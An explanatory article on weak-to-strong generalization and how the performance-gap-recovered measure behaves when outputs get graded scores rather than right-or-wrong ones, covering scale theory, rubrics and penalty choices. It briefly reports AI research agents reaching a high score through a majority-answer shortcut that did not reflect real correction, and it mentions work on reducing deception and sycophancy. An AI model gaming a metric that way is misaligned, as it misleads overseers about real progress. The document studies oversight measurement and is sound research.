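# Measuring how far a strong model corrects a weak supervisor when outputs are graded, not right or wrong

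## Weak supervisors, strong students and the share of the gap recovered

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model to outperform, on a given task, the less capable model whose flawed outputs it learned from. Researchers study it because people may have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and training a large model on a small one's outputs is a version of that problem they can run now. Their usual measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR), the strong model's improvement over the weak one as a fraction of the improvement that perfect training data would have brought. They developed PGR mainly on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. But summaries, explanations and chat replies come in many degrees of quality, and a flawed one can improve without becoming correct.

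### The experiment

The setup and the measure come from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Companies at the time steered their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training reinforces the highly rated ones. That works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues imagined an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Reviewers couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user asked or was safe to run, so their ratings would contain mistakes, and it was unclear how a model would generalize from them. The researchers had no such assistant to experiment on, so they used a small model as the supervisor instead of a human.

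The weak supervisor is a small model that researchers finetune (train further on one task) with correct answers. They then collect its answers to new questions and use them, mistakes included, to train a much larger model, the strong student. They also train another copy of the large model on correct answers to get the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do with error-free data. The researchers test all three models on the same questions and grade them against the correct answers. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

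Burns and colleagues hoped the student would outperform its supervisor, even though training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's answers, because a large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. If the student can already tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, the supervisor only has to show it what the task is, and labels with many errors may be enough for that.

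They also gave two reasons why the experiment may make the real problem look easier than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than a large model copies a small model's. Pretraining text also contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, but may contain no superhuman answers.

### The formula

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling's score − supervisor's score)

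Burns and colleagues give a small example from image recognition. The supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, labeled 56.6 percent of the test images correctly. A student built on a more capable vision model reached 60.7 percent, against a ceiling of 63.7. It recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58 percent. A second student, built on an even stronger vision model, reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9, recovering 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 41.5 percent. The second student is more accurate but has a lower PGR because the gap between the supervisor and its ceiling is larger.

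A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1 (or 100 percent). EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, has a PGR of 0. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. The measure is useful only when there is a gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, because that gap is the denominator. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all had near-perfect scores on them, and found a positive PGR on each of the other 21.

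PGR is a reasonable guide to how far a student outdoes its supervisor, but a poor guide to how much the supervision helped, because it leaves out the strong model's score before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on answers from a 1-billion-parameter one and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The small model scored 43.1 percent, the student 74.7 and the ceiling 81.2, so PGR is 83 percent. But the large model had already scored 73.8 before this training, which added only 0.9 points out of a possible 7.4. *Trust Functions* measures recovery from that starting point instead of from the supervisor's score, which gives 12 percent for the same run.

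### Correction when answers are right or wrong

PGR is a ratio of averages, so to see what the student does with the supervisor's mistakes, we have to compare their answers question by question. Suppose the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, the ceiling is 900, and two students each get 800 right. Both students then have a PGR of 50 percent.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
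| Supervisor right, student agrees | 665 | 700 |
| Supervisor right, student disagrees | 35 | 0 |
| Supervisor wrong, student agrees | 165 | 200 |
| Supervisor wrong, student disagrees | 135 | 100 |
| Student's correct answers | 800 | 800 |
| Agreement with supervisor | 83% | 90% |

A student corrects the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong and the student is right. If there are only two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right, but in chess it can reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad move. Student A corrected 135 of the supervisor's 300 errors, or 45 percent, while student B corrected only a third. Student A also gave wrong answers in 35 cases where the supervisor was right. PGR subtracts those losses from the corrections, so the two students have the same PGR.

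Burns and colleagues found that students trained on the weak labels with no special technique agreed with their supervisors often, and frequently more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, a student can agree with its correct answers on at most 70 percent of the questions, so any agreement beyond that consists of copied mistakes.

More surprisingly, larger students in the same analysis copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. The trend was strongest on the questions where the supervisor was wrong.

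The likely explanation is that some errors are hard for a strong model to learn. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) split the training inputs into correctly and wrongly labeled ones and worked out when a student departs from the wrong labels, an effect they call pseudolabel correction. Roughly, if most inputs similar to a mislabeled one are labeled correctly, and the student treats similar inputs alike, it cannot reproduce the mistake without also getting many of those similar inputs wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) summarize the theory since then in similar terms: the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

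Burns and colleagues tested the opposite extreme by stating the supervisor's answer in every prompt. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by copying that answer, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. This is the more relevant result if future models can easily predict people's mistakes.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also took account of whether the ceiling model was right. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students were right on 71.9 percent of the questions where the ceiling was right and the supervisor was wrong, and on 42.2 percent of those where the supervisor was right and the ceiling was wrong. So students learn some things from a supervisor that the same model does not learn from correct labels, and the ceiling's accuracy is not a strict upper limit on theirs. The ceiling averaged 86.3 percent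 in these experiments, while a model that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling got right would have reached 89.2 percent.

### The figures so far

The 2023 results varied widely by task. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language benchmarks into yes-or-no questions, on which students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two chat replies a person preferred, PGR was usually around 10 percent and almost never above 20.

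Special techniques helped in some settings. The best known adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It does not always help, however. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried it with GPT-2 as the supervisor on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and the student scored 62.2 percent, below its supervisor's 64.9 percent. The ceiling was 89.9 percent, so the PGR was about −11 percent.

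Some of these numbers are now much higher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students only on the weak labels that a separate network classified as likely to be correct, and the students matched the ceiling models in most of the multiple-choice settings they tried. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent a week tuning existing methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked on the same task for five days and reached 0.97.

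A PGR near 1 does not always mean that the strong model has corrected its supervisor. On a math task, the same agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem is often correct, a shortcut that needs neither the supervisor's labels nor the strong model's knowledge. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

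Reward modeling and chat preference tasks concern the quality of replies, but they are also scored as right or wrong. The model under test picks one of two replies instead of writing its own, and the researchers count how often its pick matches the label.

### One flawed summary

In a summarization task, the student does have to write something. Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council voted 7 to 4 to close the harbor bridge for nine months from March, that the repairs will cost $2.3 million, and that nearby shopkeepers expect to lose trade. The supervisor summarizes it as "The council voted unanimously to close the harbor bridge for nine months." After training on thousands of summaries like that one, the student writes "Councilors voted 7 to 4 to shut the harbor bridge in March for repairs costing $2.3 million."

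Has the student corrected the supervisor? The student got the vote right and added the date and the cost. But it dropped the nine months, which might matter most to a reader who drives across the bridge, and it still left out the shopkeepers.

The definition from the previous examples does not help here because it needs a right answer, and this article has many acceptable summaries. *References Matter* (2025) compares summaries that different people wrote of the same text and reports substantial differences in wording, grammar and meaning. Agreement with the supervisor is also uninformative. Two summaries almost never match word for word, so if agreement means an exact match, the student disagrees with its supervisor on almost every article, whether or not it has fixed anything.

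A pass mark would reduce this case to right or wrong, but the result would depend on where the mark was set. If a summary must have no false statements and no important omissions, both summaries fail and the student has corrected nothing. If it must only have no false statements, the supervisor's summary fails, the student's passes, and the correction is complete. Neither result fairly describes a summary that improved but still has important omissions. Measuring correction in graded outputs therefore requires defining when an output counts as partly fixed, which is unnecessary for yes-or-no questions.

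Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks to future work. Their chess puzzles required the model to produce a move, but each puzzle has a single best move. Their confidence technique also relies on the yes-or-no format, because one step balances the student's predictions between the possible answers, and they considered this step practical only when there are few answers.

Researchers give open-ended outputs a graded score, and three kinds are common. A rubric score is the share of points an output earns on a list of criteria, such as "gives the correct vote" or "mentions the cost". A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, a person or another model, prefers one model's outputs to an opponent's. A rating, such as the Elo rating used in chess, is a single number for a model's strength, calculated from many such comparisons.

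Researchers already use graded scores to evaluate weak-to-strong students. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), for example, reports win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat replies. Such scores can replace accuracies in the PGR formula. But unlike a point of accuracy, which is always one more right answer in every hundred, a point on a graded score may not always represent the same improvement.

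## What a score must mean before a fraction of a gap makes sense

Suppose a judge grades summaries from 1 to 10, and the supervisor's summaries average 4, the student's 6 and the ceiling's 8. PGR is (6 − 4) / (8 − 4), or 0.50. Reading this as half of the possible improvement assumes that going from 4 to 6 is as large an improvement as going from 6 to 8. But the judge's scores may only give an order, in which an 8 is better than a 6 and a 6 is better than a 4.

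### Ordinal and interval scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens named these two kinds of scale. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without coming much closer to agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) traced the disagreement to the meaning of "measurement" and proposed classifying scales by how we can change their numbers without making them less useful.

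An ordinal scale gives only an order. In one of Stevens's examples, the hardness of minerals, a harder mineral gets a higher number, but the size of the difference means nothing, so any other numbers in the same order would do. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that a survey could label its five levels of satisfaction 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 instead of 1 to 5 and lose no information.

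On an interval scale, equal differences in score represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. Its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Ratios of differences, however, do not depend on where zero is. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half the rise from 10 to 30, and the ratio is the same in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. PGR is also a ratio of differences, so it needs equal intervals but not a true zero.

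Stevens also gave a quick test. If the numbers still serve their purpose after we square or cube them, they do not form an interval scale.

### Which changes of scale leave PGR alone

Stevens's rule, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates it, is to use only statistics that stay the same when we switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers, such as lengths in inches and in centimeters. PGR passes this test on an interval scale. Let W, S and C be the average scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling. Multiply each by a positive constant a and add a constant b:

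(aS + b − aW − b) / (aC + b − aW − b) = a(S − W) / a(C − W) = (S − W) / (C − W)

Replacing every score x with ax + b (where a ≠ 0) doesn't change the performance gap recovered (PGR), because b cancels within each difference and a cancels in the ratio. For example, converting scores out of 10 into percentages gives the same PGR.

Other order-preserving transformations can change it. Squaring 4, 6 and 8 gives 16, 36 and 64, and PGR falls from 0.50 to 20/48, or 0.42. Taking square roots instead raises it to 0.54. To see that only multiplying and shifting are always safe, suppose a transformation f leaves PGR the same for every possible student score x, with the supervisor and ceiling fixed:

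(f(x) − f(W)) / (f(C) − f(W)) = (x − W) / (C − W)

Solving for f(x) gives f(W) plus a constant times (x − W). That is a straight line, so f can only multiply and shift.

If the scale is purely ordinal, we can move the student's 6 anywhere between the supervisor's 4 and the ceiling's 8, so PGR can take any value between 0 and 1. We know only that the student did better than the supervisor and worse than the ceiling.

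Order-preserving transformations affect rankings by PGR less than they affect the PGR values, at least if we transform only the models' average scores. Two students with the same supervisor and ceiling have the same denominator, so the one with the higher average has the higher PGR, and the transformation keeps that average higher. The ranking can change when students have different supervisors and ceilings. Suppose one student scores 4 between a supervisor at 1 and a ceiling at 7, and another scores 8.4 between a supervisor at 8 and a ceiling at 9. Their PGRs are 0.50 and 0.40. Squaring all the average scores changes the PGRs to 0.31 and 0.39, which reverses the ranking.

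### Transforming each output's score

The judge scores individual outputs, though, and those scores are then averaged. If the judge's scale is ordinal, the relevant transformation applies to each output's score before averaging, and it can reverse the ranking of two students. In the following example, each model summarizes two articles.

| | Scores | Average | PGR | Average of squares | PGR from squares |
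|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4, 4 | 4 | | 16 | |
| Student A | 5, 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.19 |
| Student B | 1, 8 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 32.5 | 0.34 |
| Ceiling | 8, 8 | 8 | | 64 | |

Student A has the higher average score, but student B has the higher average when the scores are squared. Squaring makes differences between high scores count for more than equal differences between low ones, so student B's excellent summary more than makes up for its terrible one. Whether an excellent summary should make up for a terrible one depends on what people use the summaries for, so we can't decide it from the judge's scores.

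We can check whether an order-preserving transformation could reverse the students' ranking by counting how many outputs reach each possible score. Both of student A's summaries reach 5 and only one of student B's does, but only student B has a summary that reaches 8. If one student were level or ahead at every score, no such transformation could put it behind. The same check between a student and its supervisor shows whether a transformation could change the sign of PGR.

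Rounding can make averages misleading even when a judge's scores are evenly spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, consider a rater whose opinion of a text runs evenly from 0 to 5 but who rounds it up to a whole number. Two texts worth 3.0 each get 3 and 3. Two texts worth 2.1 and 3.1 get 3 and 4, so the worse pair has the higher average. This can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart, but such small gaps are common when a new system improves slightly on an old one.

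### Pass marks as the extreme case

A pass mark turns every score below it into 0 and every other score into 1. It never ranks a worse output above a better one, but it erases the differences between outputs on the same side of the mark.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, a study of survey ratings, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) measure how unevenly a scale is spaced. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps between neighboring scores by its largest possible value. The result is 0 for an equally spaced scale and 1 for a scale with a single jump, which is what a pass mark produces.

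Pass marks also tell us how far a change of spacing can move PGR. On a scale from 1 to 4, a model's average score is 1 plus the share of its outputs that score at least 2, plus the share that score at least 3, plus the share that score 4. Changing the spacing changes how much each step counts, but not how many outputs reach it. If dₖ is the size of the step up to score k, and Wₖ, Sₖ and Cₖ are the shares of the supervisor's, student's and ceiling's outputs that score at least k, then, summing over the steps,

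PGR = Σ dₖ(Sₖ − Wₖ) / Σ dₖ(Cₖ − Wₖ)

If the ceiling is ahead of the supervisor at every pass mark, this is a weighted average of the PGRs at those marks, so it cannot fall outside their range. Kaiser and Lepinteur give the corresponding limits for ratios of regression coefficients.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs scoring at least 2 | 80% | 95% | 100% | 0.75 |
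| Outputs scoring at least 3 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Outputs scoring 4 | 10% | 15% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Average score | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.36 |

This student got rid of most of the supervisor's worst outputs but produced few excellent ones. Someone who wants to avoid terrible summaries could fairly report a PGR of 0.75, and someone who needs excellent ones could report 0.10. The average gives 0.36, which is correct only if the three steps are equally valuable. But the student beats its supervisor at every pass mark, so PGR is positive however we space the scores.

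### Average reward and success rate in the same experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported both kinds of score for AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Their supervisor was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model they finetuned on expert demonstrations. They recorded its attempts at each task, including failures, and merged them into a tree that branches wherever two attempts diverge.

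They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on these trees in two ways. One student, Tree DPO, learned to prefer the better branch at each fork. The other, MCTS, learned to imitate the most promising path found by Monte Carlo tree search. The ceiling was a model of the same size that learned from the expert demonstrations and then learned to prefer them to its own attempts.

Two of the test environments, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (a set of science experiments), give each attempt a reward between 0 and 1. A third, the household simulator AlfWorld, gives only 0 or 1, so its average reward is a success rate. The PGRs below are calculated from the scores Ye and colleagues report, with rewards multiplied by 100.

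| | Supervisor | Tree DPO | MCTS | Ceiling | PGR, Tree DPO | PGR, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward | 47.1 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| WebShop, success rate | 87.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| ScienceWorld, average reward | 41.2 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| ScienceWorld, success rate | 55.5 | 61.1 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| AlfWorld, average reward | 44.8 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

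On WebShop, the Tree DPO student closed about half the gap in reward and all of it in success rate. The success rate seems to work like a low pass mark. Success cannot mean earning the full reward, because a model that did so on 97 percent of tasks would average at least 97, not 53.2. In one example, a student completed the task with a reward of 0.5 by buying a concealer that did not meet all of the shopper's requirements. The supervisor already reached the pass mark on 87 percent of tasks, and the student could reach it on nearly all the rest while still buying many products that were only partly right.

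However, success rate does not always give the higher PGR. On ScienceWorld, the Tree DPO student's PGR was 0.90 on reward but only 0.70 on success. The MCTS student scored higher than the Tree DPO student on every measure, so the choice of measure does not change which method comes out ahead.

WebShop has 200 test tasks, so the Tree DPO student's half-point lead over the ceiling in success rate amounts to one task, and its PGR of 1.05 is no evidence that it beat the ceiling. But its PGR on reward was 0.54, and it would have had to fail about ten more tasks for its PGR on success to fall that low.

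### Is averaging ordinal ratings harmless?

Researchers routinely average ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of papers on text generation in which 31 of 38 treated their rating scales as having equal intervals, and only one justified doing so.

The usual defense of averaging ordinal scores is that it works well enough. Stevens himself wrote that the practice is, strictly speaking, improper but often leads to fruitful results, and that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the intervals are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and reject the idea that the type of scale should decide which statistics are allowed. They cite the statistician John Tukey's point that a slightly miscalibrated instrument also has slightly unequal intervals, yet treating its readings as only a ranking would waste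 much of their information. They also cite simulations in which the distinction between ordinal and interval scales made little difference to standard statistical tests on typical data.

Treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced can mislead even in simple comparisons. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that it can produce false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups, and that averaging several ratings does not solve the problem. The blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2018) gives an example using the star ratings of two movies. A t test, which treats the stars as ordinary numbers, favors one movie. A model that assumes a bell curve of underlying opinion, divided into star ratings at unevenly spaced points, strongly favors the other and fits the ratings much better. But the bell curve is also an assumption, and Kaiser and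 Lepinteur note that similar reversals can affect models of this kind.

For text generation, the problem with treating ordinal ratings as interval data may mostly be that evaluations miss real differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated evaluations based on real ratings of generated text. A model that treated the ratings as ordinal was about as likely to detect a real difference with 50 texts as the standard model was with 100.

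A statistical test can be reliable even if its numbers don't have equal intervals. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) similarly notes that the assumptions behind statistical tests rarely concern the type of scale. But PGR depends on how large one difference is relative to another, so detecting a difference is not enough.

Kaiser and Lepinteur tested both kinds of claim. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to set sliders to show how far apart they considered the scores on a life satisfaction scale. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average unevenness was about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 measure. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recomputed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing using other spacings. About 60 percent of the estimates could change sign under some spacing that kept the scores in order, but only about 25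 percent could if the spacing was no more uneven than people's answers suggested. Almost none of the papers' statistically significant main results changed sign under these plausible spacings. Ratios of estimates were much less stable, and the estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income could vary substantially.

PGR is also a ratio, and uneven steps between scores can change it a lot, as the example of 4, 6 and 8 shows. Squaring a 1-to-10 scale gives an unevenness of 0.17, about the same as the survey average, and lowers PGR from 0.50 to 0.42. Now suppose that the steps in quality from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8 are each a tenth of the average step, and the other seven steps are equal. The unevenness is again 0.17, but PGR is 0.93. If the two small steps are instead from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6, PGR is 0.07. Those last two cases are extreme, because they put the unevenness where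 it changes PGR most and assume that each model's outputs all get the same score. Scores spread over the scale would usually move PGR less. The survey respondents were also rating their own lives, and judges of summaries may space their scores differently.

Average scores are often good enough to show that a student improved, but they are much less trustworthy as evidence that it closed half the gap. This fits Velleman and Wilkinson's view that a scale's type depends on the question we ask. At a reception they attended, the winning raffle ticket was number 126. The number was a label for identifying the winner, but because the organizers had handed out tickets in order, it was also a count of the guests.

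Counting something useful, such as minutes of editing, gives a score with equal steps, but there is still a choice of unit. Velleman and Wilkinson give the example of a process whose duration and speed are both valid interval scales but produce different statistics. Suppose an editor needs 6 minutes to fix each of the supervisor's summaries, 3 for each of the student's and 2 for each of the ceiling's. Measured in minutes, PGR is 75 percent, because the student saves 3 of the possible 4 minutes. Measured in summaries per hour, the three models score 10, 20 and 30, and PGR is 50 percent.

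## Rubric scores as the basis of the measure

A rubric also turns quality into a count of the requirements an output meets. Whoever writes the rubric chooses the requirements, how much each is worth, and how much a mistake lowers the score. Each of these choices can change PGR.

### How a rubric score is made

A rubric for the harbor bridge article might have five criteria worth ten points in all: the 7-to-4 vote (3 points), the nine-month closure (3), the March start (2), the cost (1) and the shopkeepers (1). The judge checks a summary against each criterion, adds up the points and divides by ten. The supervisor's summary got the vote wrong and gave only the length of the closure, so it scores 30 percent. The student's summary gave the vote, the March start and the cost, so it scores 60 percent.

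If the rubric's author instead has drivers in mind and makes the closure worth 5 points and the vote worth 1, the supervisor's summary scores 50 percent and the student's scores 40. The same two summaries give a positive PGR under the first weights and a negative one under the second, as long as the ceiling is above both scores.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the calculation as a weighted average:

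score = Σ vₖmₖ / Σ vₖ

Here vₖ is the weight of criterion k, and mₖ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length. A model's overall score is its average over all the tasks.

Published rubrics differ mainly in how they treat an output that partly meets a criterion or gets it wrong. The strictest allow only a yes or no on each criterion. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) grades each research plan on ten such criteria and averages the verdicts. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, also avoids partial credit where possible, but it assigns up to 10 points to a criterion and deducts up to 10 for false or misleading content.

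*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) grades the long reports that AI research agents write, giving full, half or no credit on each criterion. The criteria have weights from −5 to 5. Those with negative weights describe faults, such as factual errors, and lower the total if the report has them. The score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights, so a perfect report scores 1 and a very bad one can score below 0.

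In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead subtract points within each criterion. They tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer. For clinical decisions, a criterion scores 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if the response is correct but incomplete, 0 if the response omits the matter and −0.5 if the response is wrong. All criteria in a response have equal weight, and they clip each response's score to a scale of 0 to 100 before averaging.

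Clipping can hide a large improvement. Suppose the supervisor meets one criterion out of ten and gets nine wrong, for a total of −35, which is clipped to 0. The student meets the same criterion, gets two wrong and omits the other seven, for a total of 0. The student makes seven fewer false statements than the supervisor, but their clipped scores are the same. If both models score 75 on a second task and the ceiling scores 95 on both tasks, PGR is 0 with clipping and 0.23 without it.

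Gunjal and colleagues word criteria about faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that a response earns points for avoiding a fault instead of losing points for committing it. If scores are not clipped, this wording shifts and rescales all scores on a task in the same way, so PGR on that task does not change. But it can change PGR over many tasks, because it rescales the scores on some tasks more than on others.

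The main argument for yes-or-no criteria is that judges agree on them more often. Sharma and colleagues scored the same reports with partial credit allowed and then with partial credit counted as none. Agreement between model judges and human experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.53–0.57 with partial credit to 0.72–0.76 without it. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a comparison of 3,695 verdicts also favored yes-or-no scoring for all three judges. Some of the increase in agreement is automatic, because merging two categories removes every disagreement between them. The drawback of yes-or-no scoring is that a student gets no credit for turning an omission into a half-met criterion.

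Partial credit raised all the scores in *ResearchRubrics* but barely changed the relative gaps between them. The research agents from Perplexity, OpenAI and Google scored 56.6, 66.4 and 67.7 percent with partial credit, and 48.7, 59.7 and 61.5 percent without it. If they had been the supervisor, student and ceiling, PGR would have been 0.88 with partial credit and 0.86 without. Partial credit affects PGR more when one model has many more half-met criteria than the others.

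Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. Training on these ratings worked better overall than training on weighted sums. But the points on the rating scale may not be evenly spaced, and a single rating doesn't show which criteria the output met.

### Deleting an error or correcting it

Suppose a judge grades chat replies on ten equally weighted criteria, using Zhang and colleagues' scoring. The supervisor's reply meets four criteria, partly meets two, omits two and gets two wrong, so it scores 40 + 10 + 0 − 10 = 40. Student A gives the same reply without the two false statements and scores 50. Student B replaces the false statements with true ones and scores 70. The ceiling meets nine criteria and partly meets the tenth, so it scores 95.

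| Scoring rule | Supervisor | Student A (deletes) | Student B (corrects) | Ceiling | PGR, A | PGR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial 0.5, wrong −0.5 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 95 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Partial 0.5, wrong −1 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Partial 0.5, wrong 0 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 95 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Only met criteria count | 40 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0.40 |

Student A gets credit only if a false statement scores lower than saying nothing. If the penalty for getting a criterion wrong is p, deleting a false statement raises the score by p and correcting it raises the score by 1 + p. Deletion is worth a third as much as correction when the penalty is 0.5, and half as much when it is 1.

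The right penalty depends on what people do with the output. Zhang and colleagues note that assigning a cancer the wrong stage can lead to the wrong treatment, so a response that leaves the stage out may well be better than one that gets it wrong. In a list of tests to order, a missing test might be as harmful as a wrong one.

The penalty's effect also depends on which kind of failure is more common. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the stage, the models got 48.2 percent of the decision criteria wrong and omitted 3.1 percent. When they asked which tests to order before diagnosis, the models got only 0.3 percent wrong but omitted 33.4 percent. A heavier penalty would therefore lower the staging scores a lot and barely change the test-ordering scores. Reporting the error and omission rates separately, as Zhang and colleagues do, also shows whether a student corrects its supervisor's false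 statements or just leaves them out.

### Recovery on each criterion

If the same criteria apply to every output, we can calculate a PGR for each criterion from the share of outputs that meet it. In the following example, three models summarize council decisions, and all four criteria have equal weight.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the decision correctly | 70% | 90% | 95% | 0.80 |
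| Says when it takes effect | 40% | 70% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Says who is affected | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Names the town | 94% | 96% | 95% | 2.00 |
| Total score | 56% | 69% | 87.5% | 0.41 |

The student recovered most of the gap on the first two criteria and none of it on the third, where the gap was largest. From the total alone, a reader would think it had made a moderate correction on every criterion. If the supervisor's summaries almost always omit who is affected, the student may have learned that a summary should leave this out.

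As with pass marks, the total PGR is a weighted average of the PGRs for each criterion if the ceiling scores higher than the weak supervisor on every criterion. Each criterion counts in proportion to its weight and its gap. The town's name has a PGR of 2.00, but its gap is only one point, so it hardly affects the total. A plain average of the four PGRs would be 0.89, mostly because of the town's name.

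Many rubrics are written for a single task, so no criterion appears twice, but researchers can group similar criteria. Zhang and colleagues score five groups separately, which reveals differences that a combined score could hide. When the task was to choose tests, GPT-5.1 scored 94.3 on using the evidence in the patient's record, and HealthGPT-Pro-4B, a small medical model, scored 93.1. On the decisions themselves, GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 and HealthGPT-Pro-4B scored 37.3. Sharma and colleagues separate mandatory criteria from optional ones because a combined score of 60 percent could mean that a report lacks something essential or only that it lacks polish.

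### A trained ceiling or a perfect score

A rubric has a maximum score, so researchers can measure how far a student has moved toward a perfect score without training a ceiling model. In the ten-criterion example, using a perfect score instead of the ceiling makes little difference because the ceiling scores 95. Student B gains 30 of the 55 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, and 30 of the 60 points between the supervisor and a perfect score. If the ceiling scored only 75, student B's PGR would be 0.86, while its recovery toward a perfect score would still be 0.50.

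Low ceilings are plausible on hard rubrics. On *PaperGym*'s test of innovation in research plans, Qwen3-1.7B scored 10.8 percent before training and GPT-5.1 scored 36.6 percent. A student that rose from 10.8 to 36.6 would cover only 29 percent of the distance to 100.

The trained ceiling is the better reference for measuring how well weak supervision replaces good training data. However, a student can reach a PGR of 1 and still write poor plans if the ceiling's plans are poor. Recovery toward the maximum score shows how much quality is still missing, at least if a perfect score is possible. A short summary, for example, may be unable to meet twenty criteria no matter how good the model is.

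An August 2026 study from Anthropic measures progress toward a perfect score and calls it headroom closed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. They were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model less capable. For each benchmark,

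headroom closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

This formula replaces the ceiling with a perfect score. It also starts from the untrained model instead of the supervisor, as *Trust Functions* does. Chen and colleagues then take the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. Closing 90 percent of the headroom on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third gives 43 percent instead of 63. If the model doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks, the overall result is 0.

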